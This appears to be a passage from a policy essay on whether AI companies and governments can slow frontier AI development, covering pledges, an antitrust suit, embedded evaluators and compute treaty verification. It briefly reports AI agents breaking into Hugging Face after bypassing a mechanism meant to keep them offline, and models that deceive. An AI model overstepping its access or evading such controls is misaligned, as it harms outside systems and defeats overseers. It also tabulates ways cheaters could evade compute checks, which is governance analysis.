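The United States lost little when Nixon renounced biological weapons, because it still had its nuclear deterrent. The best case for people who distrust restraint is Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation. The Soviet Union was able and willing to build these weapons after Nixon's decision, and neither the American example nor the Biological Weapons Convention, which it had signed, deterred it. The Soviet lead was alarming and endangered many people, including those living near the laboratories. An American germ arsenal would not have protected them, but vaccines and better intelligence might have, and the convention allowed both.

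The Soviet case further weakens the argument that if one country doesn't build a weapon, another will. Soviet officials such as Alibek thought that the Americans were secretly building biological weapons, and built them themselves.

How bad it would be to come second is also in dispute for AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites an analysis by Coates, who concludes that a country with sole possession of powerful AI would probably not gain a decisive advantage over the others. The paper also warns that a frightened rival might start a preventive war against a country that seemed about to come first, and it proposes that the United States reduce this danger by visibly holding back. If that is right, a government that races because it fears coming second may increase its risk of being attacked.

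### The limits of the evidence

The German bomb and the missile gap are famous partly because officials overestimated their rivals so badly. Officials have also underestimated rivals. Groves, for example, expected the Soviet Union to take far longer to build a bomb than it did. Anyone who studies only the overestimates will conclude that rivals are usually slower than they seem.

There are also too few cases to test the seven conditions properly. If each condition is either present or absent, they can combine in 128 ways, but historians have perhaps a few dozen well-documented cases. The ratings also involve judgement. Vermeer rates genetic engineering as not dual-use, based on policy at the time of Asilomar, although the Soviet Union was then secretly preparing to use it for weapons.

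Successful secrecy is hard to study because most cases of it are still secret. The public knows about Cocks's encryption system only because GCHQ eventually declassified it. Even when a secret is famous, it is hard to tell how well it was kept. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, found almost nothing published on what the Axis powers knew about the Allied bomb. He points out that Germany's failure to build a bomb is weak evidence that secrecy worked, because German officials might have heard about the American project and not believed it.

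Technologies that nobody builds leave few records. Maas argues that this makes people underestimate how common restraint is, because they remember the weapons that were built far better than proposals like Teller's for a 10-gigaton bomb. This is a good point, and Maas has since gathered about 160 candidate cases. But a list of abandoned technologies can't show how often people abandon them unless we also know how many tempting technologies there were. Restraint would be normal if there were 200, but would happen only 1% of the time if there were 16,000.

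Some of the 160 cases may not be examples of restraint. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a feeling that petrol cars were more masculine and better suited to touring, but poor batteries are an obvious alternative explanation. He also blames bureaucratic infighting for the delay in the Soviet ICBM force, whereas the American estimate of 1961 explained it as a sensible decision to wait for a better missile.

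Hatz's review has a different limitation, which is that it would have excluded a work that studied the nuclear record and concluded that it offered no advice about AI. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for works in English, followed up their references, and kept those that examined nuclear history or theory in some depth and made recommendations about AI. The 43 works that qualified deal with the early years of a new technology, international strategy, international institutions, or domestic safety rules.

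Critics of comparing AI with nuclear technology say that AI is software, that private companies lead its development, and that experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that the comparison is useful even where the two technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, helps identify policies that won't transfer, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a fair reason to draw ideas from nuclear history. But if the comparison is useful whether or not the cases are alike, its usefulness is not evidence of how likely a policy is to work.

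People can also pick the part of nuclear history that suits their conclusion. Those who want a government crash programme for AI cite the Manhattan Project, and those who want international inspectors cite the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scholars can draw opposite lessons from the same episode. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues treat the failure of the Baruch Plan as a warning against proposals that lock in one country's lead, while Emery-Xu and colleagues want to revive the idea of international control that the plan grew out of.

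## Can AI companies agree to slow down?

Joliot turned down Szilard's plan in 1939 partly because its only visible sponsors were two refugees with no authority. In 2026, the people who proposed slowing down AI included the heads of the companies building it, who had far more power to carry out their plan but also a more obvious conflict of interest.

### The July statement

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve too fast for anyone to understand or control it. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

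They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that nobody was willing to stop alone.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement because it would help create "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Common knowledge is useful in a stag hunt, where each side holds back only if it expects the others to. But employees can't commit their employers, and most of the signatories had no say over when their company trained its next model.

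### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for two reasons. First, he said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, he was alarmed by the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

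Amodei thought the 2023 proposals for a pause had made little sense because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a serious cyberattack, so nobody could study how to prevent such behaviour. Current models show plenty of such behaviour. He believed that an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting models to behave as intended) could greatly reduce the danger.

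The plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access".
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China's.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. It could not take the second without its rivals.

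The heads of three other AI companies responded to the essay within hours. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports their replies as presented in a later lawsuit. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and committed his company to the first step. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward and linked it to an industry standards body he had proposed two months earlier. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together for several weeks.

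This was a much warmer reception than Szilard got, but nobody who replied specified how much slower progress should be or which company would delay which model.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers for AI. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker NVIDIA. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

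1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

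The companies also promised to ensure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, and to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord leaves open the possibility of later laws but creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. The third resembles Amodei's first step, and the other three are mostly good management. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that several of the practices were already in place at the companies that signed. They had not always worked. The model that broke into Hugging Face had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web.

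The signing also showed disagreement about what came next. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Sacks had earlier said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

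The table compares what the five model developers have said with what they have reportedly done.

| Company | Position on slowing down | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei proposed it | Signed the Accord, started work with embedded evaluators, delayed a training run |
| OpenAI | Altman agreed | Signed the Accord, promised to admit evaluators, held talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, postponed its stock market listing |
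| Google | Hassabis agreed | Signed the Accord, held talks with Anthropic and OpenAI |
| SpaceXAI | Musk agreed | Signed the Accord, proposed that rivals test each other's models |
| Meta | Its AI chief scientist signed the July statement | Signed the Accord |

OpenAI's postponed listing is hard to interpret. Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions", and a private company faces less pressure from the stock market. But according to Basu, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who presumably want growth as well. On the day of the Accord, it announced a new personal assistant and other products designed to make AI more independent.

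### Why an agreement might be illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. A company that slows down by itself has made no agreement, so this part of the law doesn't apply. Slowing down is usually lawful even if rivals notice and each independently decides to do the same. But if five companies meet and plan six-week delays to their models together, a court may treat them as a cartel that has agreed to sell worse products, and they could face enormous damages.

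Regulators have punished agreements of this kind. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. That agreement harmed the public, whereas pacing is meant to protect it. American courts have been reluctant to accept this distinction. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court replied that Congress had already chosen competition, and that anyone who wanted an exception should ask Congress for one.

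On 18 September four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent other subscribers across the country, and are asking for an injunction and triple damages. They argue that the companies' agreement to slow down was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint cites no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

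Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) quotes Amodei's suggestion that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's reply as proof that they went ahead anyway.

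In a stag hunt, where each company will slow down only if it trusts its rivals to do the same, a public pledge helps build that trust. But the pledge is also evidence of an agreement in an antitrust case.

The plaintiffs cannot point to higher prices, so they argue that subscribers will pay the same price for models that have improved less than they would have under competition. Suppose 10 million people subscribe and the slowdown makes each subscription worth $1 less per month. The loss over a year is $120 million, which the court would triple to $360 million. These numbers are invented, and the real loss would be very hard to estimate because nobody can observe the models the companies would otherwise have released.

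The complaint concedes that the alleged slowdown has not yet affected any product. It also has to show that a series of friendly posts amounts to an agreement to restrict output, but Altman clearly committed OpenAI only to admitting evaluators, which does not restrict output. The talks that Lehane confirmed may matter more, depending on what the companies discussed.

By early October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, but none had responded and the court had not certified a class. The responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the first case conference is scheduled for 23 December. Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation, because company lawyers will worry about every meeting until a court dismisses the case.

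### Should the companies get an exemption?

The White House ceremony probably doesn't protect the companies. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not excuse an agreement on prices by showing that government officials had known of it and tacitly approved. The plaintiffs similarly argue that Congress has enacted no exemption for AI companies and no agency has ordered them to coordinate.

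Supporters of an exemption can argue that the present law makes a dangerous race harder to stop. If every company would prefer to slow down as long as the others did, the threat of triple damages keeps them from finding this out. A narrow waiver would also let engineers warn each other about dangerous behaviour in their models without first consulting a lawyer.

The main argument against an exemption is that a safety agreement and a cartel can look the same from outside. Companies that may legally discuss how fast to improve their products can use the discussion to protect their profits. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, objects to leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between the most powerful technology companies. The administration has also shown little interest in easing the companies' legal burdens. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reports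 that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent refused to let the government become a liability shield for AI companies, though he was not discussing an antitrust waiver specifically.

An antitrust exemption would also permit an agreement but not require one, so a company that refused to join could keep improving its models while the others waited. A law that set limits for every company would deal with both problems. Competitors may lobby for one together, because American courts protect joint appeals to the government even when the resulting law would reduce competition. The July statement was such an appeal.

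The case for an antitrust exemption therefore depends on what the companies want to discuss. Sharing test results and incident reports is fairly easy to defend, since it need not slow any product. An agreement to slow development is much riskier to exempt unless a public authority approves the limit and can end it. The United States has a rough model in the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. Medical suppliers used such an agreement during the COVID-19 pandemic. Nobody has tested whether such an agreement could cover a slowdown in AI.

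### Copying instead of agreeing

Companies can also copy each other's restraint without agreeing to anything. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how he tries to encourage this. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. After a few of these messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

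The embedded evaluators fit this account quite well. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called them a "great idea" and promised to follow. But evaluators are a relatively small burden for a company. A delay is harder to spread by example because the first company to slow down gives its rivals a chance to win its customers, and they benefit most by not slowing down too. Amodei also admits a tension in his strategy, since a leading company has more influence over the others but speeds up the whole field by staying in the lead.

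### How evaluators would check promises

Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but most of what matters for the pace of development happens earlier. Suppose a company promises to wait two weeks after training a model before using it to help build the next one. Nobody outside the company would know when the training ended or what the engineers did afterwards, so the company could break the promise unnoticed. Rivals who suspect this have a reason to break their own promises.

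Amodei's embedded evaluators would work inside the company, with desks, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. In the example, they could look up when training ended and ask the engineers what the model had been doing since. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks.

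Unlike bank supervisors, evaluators whom a company lets in voluntarily have no legal powers, so they can find a broken promise but can't order the company to keep it. Even access and legal powers together do not guarantee that problems get fixed. Supervisors had identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank well before it collapsed in 2023, but they did not make the bank fix them in time.

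*Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a different check proposed by Musk, in which rival companies test each other's models before release. Rivals have the skill and motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them. They would also learn about a competitor's product during testing, and a similar problem has blocked many arms inspections. Testing a model just before release would also reveal little about how fast the company is improving the models it keeps to itself. An independent evaluator is better placed to see a company's secrets without using them against it, provided the evaluator doesn't depend on the company for future work.

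By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. METR's autumn assessment is the clearest example so far of what outsiders can learn. Because of Anthropic's redactions, a rival company deciding whether to slow down would have to take METR's conclusion on trust.

Evaluators also depend on employees to speak frankly. After the dispute over Korbak's contacts with METR, OpenAI's staff may be careful about what they tell an evaluator who works in their office.

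### Six weeks or three days

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary.

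Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make all frontier companies wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026) gives the middle values of the group's very wide ranges in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

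| Measure | What it postpones | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |

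The six-week delay gains so little because Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep finding better methods in the meantime, and the delayed model will benefit from them. The waiting period is shorter but applies to each new frontier model, and it interrupts the process that worries Amodei most, in which each model helps build its successor. Lifland thinks the estimated effect of the pretraining delay is slightly too low. The estimate for the longer waiting period is generous, since it assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

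Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with Lifland's figure. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, it could lose half its lead by delaying six weeks, yet barely change when the world gets dangerous AI.

The number of days gained also doesn't fully measure the benefit. Six weeks spent making a model much harder to steal could prevent a theft that would undo years of restraint. An evaluator could check whether Anthropic used the time that well.

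Lifland's larger objection is that the approach does not go far enough. He thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and he wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he has also said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The two men therefore disagree mainly about how hard the safety problem is. Six weeks is a much larger share of the time needed if solving it takes one year than if it takes ten.

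### Whose interest does pacing serve?

A company that is ahead has an obvious reason to want everyone to slow down, since a common limit on the rate of progress could keep it in front. New safety requirements are also usually easier for large companies to afford. This commercial motive shows in Amodei's statement that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing "commercial advantage". He acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of seeking regulation for this reason.

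Some evidence suggests that AI companies can show restraint despite competition. Altman and Musk supported the proposal although they run rival companies, and the July signatories came from several employers. Anthropic also delayed its model without a promise that anyone else would do the same. It had become a listed company less than two weeks before announcing the delay, so it now has shareholders who may dislike delays.

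Which rule a company proposes also matters. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier mainly restrains the leader, while companies that are behind can keep working. A cap on everyone's rate of improvement favours the leader because it preserves the existing order. Anthropic's 14-day experiment is a waiting period, which makes it more persuasive than the general call for limits. Neither rule is evidence of whether the danger is real, and a company can profit from describing a danger and still be right about it.

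### Companies policing themselves

Sacks's view that developers should be responsible for safety has some merit, because they understand their models best and can act faster than a legislature. But the government is asking companies to police themselves while leaving them exposed to lawsuits if they agree on how much restraint to show, so it will mostly get the precautions that each company is willing to take alone.

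Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* that voluntary commitments are a start, but safety will require enforceable standards and independent oversight. The events of September support him. On the day of the Accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A second internal team and a board committee might have caught the problem, but they might also have deferred to the same executives.

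The biologists at Asilomar also judged the risks of their own work, and their rules became enforceable only when the National Institutes of Health could withdraw a laboratory's grants. Frontier AI companies have no comparable funder. Nick Reese, a former technology official at the Department of Homeland Security, suggested to the Associated Press that the AI industry should measure success as airlines do, by arriving on time and not crashing, but airlines achieved their safety record under a regulator that can ground their planes.

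Amodei now proposes something similar in his second essay, a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He asks for a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of measuring AI risk is so poor, but he supports giving the government this power because he trusts the companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own.

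## Can governments restrain AI development together?

The law Amodei wants would bind companies under American jurisdiction, but not their competitors in China. If China ignored an American slowdown, the United States might soon abandon it, so a lasting slowdown probably needs an agreement between the two governments. So far, they have mainly agreed to continue talks.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

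China announced a dialogue on AI with the United States after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, but the American government at first did not, as CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted. Officials from the two countries held the first round in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

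President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington. According to the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two countries set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), lists the same two steps and adds that the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

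On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly about serious incidents, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, a week later, neither government had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning.

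The channel could still be useful. If American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Chinese servers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's, Chinese officials might mistake it for a deliberate attack, and a quick call could correct them. This kind of cooperation is easy to agree on because a warning reveals few secrets and neither side has to stop doing anything.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to the Chinese report of the meeting, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued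 efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), but the report doesn't mention a military agreement. Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the same summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### A draft treaty

The most detailed proposal for going further is a treaty drafted by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty aims to stop anyone from building AI that is much smarter than humans at every mental task until people know how to do so safely, which could take decades.

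The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council that could later admit other countries. The main limits are on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Researchers count this in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as multiplications.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
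| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the maximum, and it was not among the largest models even in 2025. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones on that scale.

To enforce the limits, the members would find the world's AI chips and move them into monitored data centres. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s anywhere else. The H100 is an NVIDIA chip widely used for training, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The members would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes compliance harder to check. They would use interviews and whistleblowers to find anyone who continued this research in secret.

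Countries that did not join would be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and could face sanctions and visa bans. If these measures failed, the members could disrupt a dangerous project. That threat might work against a small country, but it is much less believable against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons. The main penalty for either would therefore be that the other resumed its own AI development.

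Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed treaty would mean giving up useful technology and America's lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, create some openings for authoritarian abuse, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing to build superintelligence is more dangerous. They also admit that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist.

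### How inspectors could find a large training run

An inspector can't see an algorithm from outside a building, but large training runs need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Checking would go roughly as follows:

1. Inspectors count new chips at the factories. This is practical because very few companies can make advanced ones.
2. Governments trace chips already sold, using sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence and tips from employees.
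3. Owners move their chips to declared data centres, where inspectors count them again. A shortfall suggests a hidden site.
4. Analysts look for undeclared sites by their electricity use and cooling equipment, and inspectors can demand to visit a suspicious building.
5. Inside the declared sites, inspectors check whether the chips are training new models or only running existing ones.

Some rough arithmetic shows what each step can catch. Suppose an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second. A run of *C* operations on *n* chips then takes

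*C* / (*n* × 10^15) seconds.

The cap on unmonitored chips protects the upper limit on training much better than the lower one. With 16 chips, a training run of 10^24 operations takes about two years, which is presumably long enough to discourage most people. But a run of 10^22 takes only a week, so someone with a legal set of 16 chips could easily do training that is supposed to need approval.

Electricity use is a good clue only for very large training runs. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly the scale of the largest in 2025, would keep about 64,000 H100s busy for three months. Including cooling, they would draw around 90 megawatts, as much as 75,000 American homes, which is hard to hide. But 390 chips could complete a run of 10^24 operations in a month on about half a megawatt, less than many ordinary commercial buildings use.

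Counting chips has the opposite weakness. If the world had 10 million H100s and inspectors accounted for 99% of them, the missing 100,000 could complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations in two months. Those chips would draw about 140 megawatts, which analysts monitoring the power supply might detect, so a cheat would have to evade both checks.

The fifth step raises the familiar conflict between catching cheats and protecting secrets, since an inspector with free access could steal a company's model or its customers' data. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, suggested a partial solution in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of how it got from one snapshot to the next. Inspectors could then repeat a few short stretches of training and check whether the results matched. They could do this inside the developer's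 building, so the model would never leave it.

Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant devices on the chips to do more of the checking, much as the sensor at the Soviet missile factory checked a canister without opening it. Until those devices exist, inspectors would need continuing physical access. Mauricio Baker and colleagues were also hopeful about the long run in a 2025 report on verification. They identified six largely independent ways of checking large AI projects, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes, but warned that much of the technology had yet to be built or tested against a determined opponent.

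### How a cheat could get round the checks

| Check | What a cheat could do |
|---|---|
| Counting chips | Buy smuggled chips, or make them in a secret factory |
| Watching electricity use | Spread the chips over many small sites |
| Inspecting data centres | Disguise training as ordinary use |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Leave the run undeclared |
| Interviewing staff | Use a small and loyal team |

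A training run does not have to happen in one place, so a developer could spread the chips out. The run of 10^24 operations that takes 390 chips one month could use 25 sites with 16 chips each, and each site would be legal on its own. The run would take longer, because the chips have to keep exchanging updates and the internet is far slower than the cables inside a data centre. Researchers are getting better at training with fewer exchanges. Even so, a frontier-sized run would need thousands of such sites, and someone involved would probably reveal it.

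More efficient algorithms are a more serious problem, because they weaken the limits even if nobody cheats. Suppose that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 every year. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^24 in about four years, and anyone with permission could then train it. If the research restrictions slowed this improvement to a factor of 1.3 a year, the same hundredfold reduction would take more than 17 years.

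This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. The research restrictions are also the weakest part of the plan, since a new idea gives off no heat to detect and can be sent by email. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that they believed their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that progress in AI could undermine it. If Amodei is right that AI began speeding up its own development in the summer of 2026, algorithms may now be improving faster, and counting chips may be enough for less time than they hoped.

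### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though not consistently. The Commerce Department approved shipments of 879,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Not all of these chips were necessarily delivered. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of NVIDIA's H200s, the most advanced chip they can buy with a licence, because China was trying to develop its own chips.

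A new American rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres over the internet. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million points on an official scale of processing performance, or about 760 H200 chips at roughly 15,800 points each. The rule counts linked data centres together, which prevents providers from avoiding the threshold by splitting chips between sites.

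By the earlier arithmetic, even 760 chips could complete a training run at the draft treaty's upper limit in just over two weeks. The American rule is meant to keep Chinese companies behind the frontier, whereas the treaty is meant to lower the frontier.

The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that the chips will end up in China, though some American companies are exempt. And it formally cancels most of a January 2025 rule that would have controlled exports of some AI models' weights.

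Congress may soon go further. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes three measures:

- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, one generation ahead of the H200, to China for at least 18 months.
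- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips.

Export controls on AI chips could help an agreement in two ways. They may preserve an American lead, which would let American companies slow down without China overtaking them. They also involve tracking chips, which a treaty would require. Jensen Huang of NVIDIA admitted to senators that smugglers are getting computers with its chips into China, so current records of where chips are must be incomplete.

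But the controls also give China a reason to develop its own chip industry, and inspectors would find it harder to count chips from Chinese factories than chips that NVIDIA orders from a few known suppliers. Companies that learn to evade export controls could use the same skills to evade a treaty. The controls are already causing political friction. In July, Beijing denounced the proposed laws as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the latest restrictions to test the improved relations between the United States and China.

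The effect of chip export controls probably depends on whether the United States would ever lift them in exchange for an agreement. It could offer access to chips in monitored data centres as a reward for accepting inspections, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers access to peaceful nuclear technology. If Chinese leaders expect the controls to stay whatever they do, that offer gives them no reason to accept inspections. A law that bars sales for a fixed period makes such a bargain harder, though Congress could include an exception for a verified agreement.

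### Making AI research secret

Better algorithms can make a limit on chips ineffective, so a government might try to keep the algorithms secret. Congress could extend the "born secret" approach of Restricted Data to some AI research.

There is a serious case for keeping some AI research secret. A method that let a small group train a dangerous model on 16 chips would be as hard to take back as a bomb design, and its discoverer might not recognise the danger. The government could avoid much of the legal difficulty of imposing secrecy by funding the most sensitive research itself and making secrecy a condition of the funding.

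Compulsory classification of private research would be harder to defend, because courts would probably treat it as a prior restraint. The government's best precedent is the injunction against *The Progressive* over an article on the hydrogen bomb, but direct harm would be harder to prove from a paper on training methods. The treaty's research restrictions would face the same problem, because an international agreement can't remove Americans' constitutional rights, as four Supreme Court justices wrote in *Reid v. Covert* in 1957. A limit on running large computers has a better chance in court, since it mainly controls what companies do rather than what they say.

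Even a lawful system might not keep the secrets. Unlike nuclear weapons knowledge in 1946, much of the knowledge about training AI is in published papers, and the rest is spread among several American companies, their former employees and their Chinese competitors. If 2,000 people know a method and each has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that it leaks that year is 86%. For a new method known to 20 people, the chance would be about 2%, so classification makes more sense for a few new results than for a whole field.

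Secrecy would also exclude people who might notice mistakes. Academics and foreign scientists would lose access to much of the research, and outside evaluators such as METR would need security clearances. An AI laboratory cut off from outside safety researchers could miss a danger as basic as the one Feynman had to explain at Oak Ridge.

Classification would also not slow the government or companies doing the work. It could even hinder an agreement with China, because American law might then forbid showing inspectors the evidence they needed.

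### The dispute over China

Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Slowing down a little while staying ahead is meant to keep an authoritarian state from building powerful AI first, and it doesn't require trusting the Chinese government.

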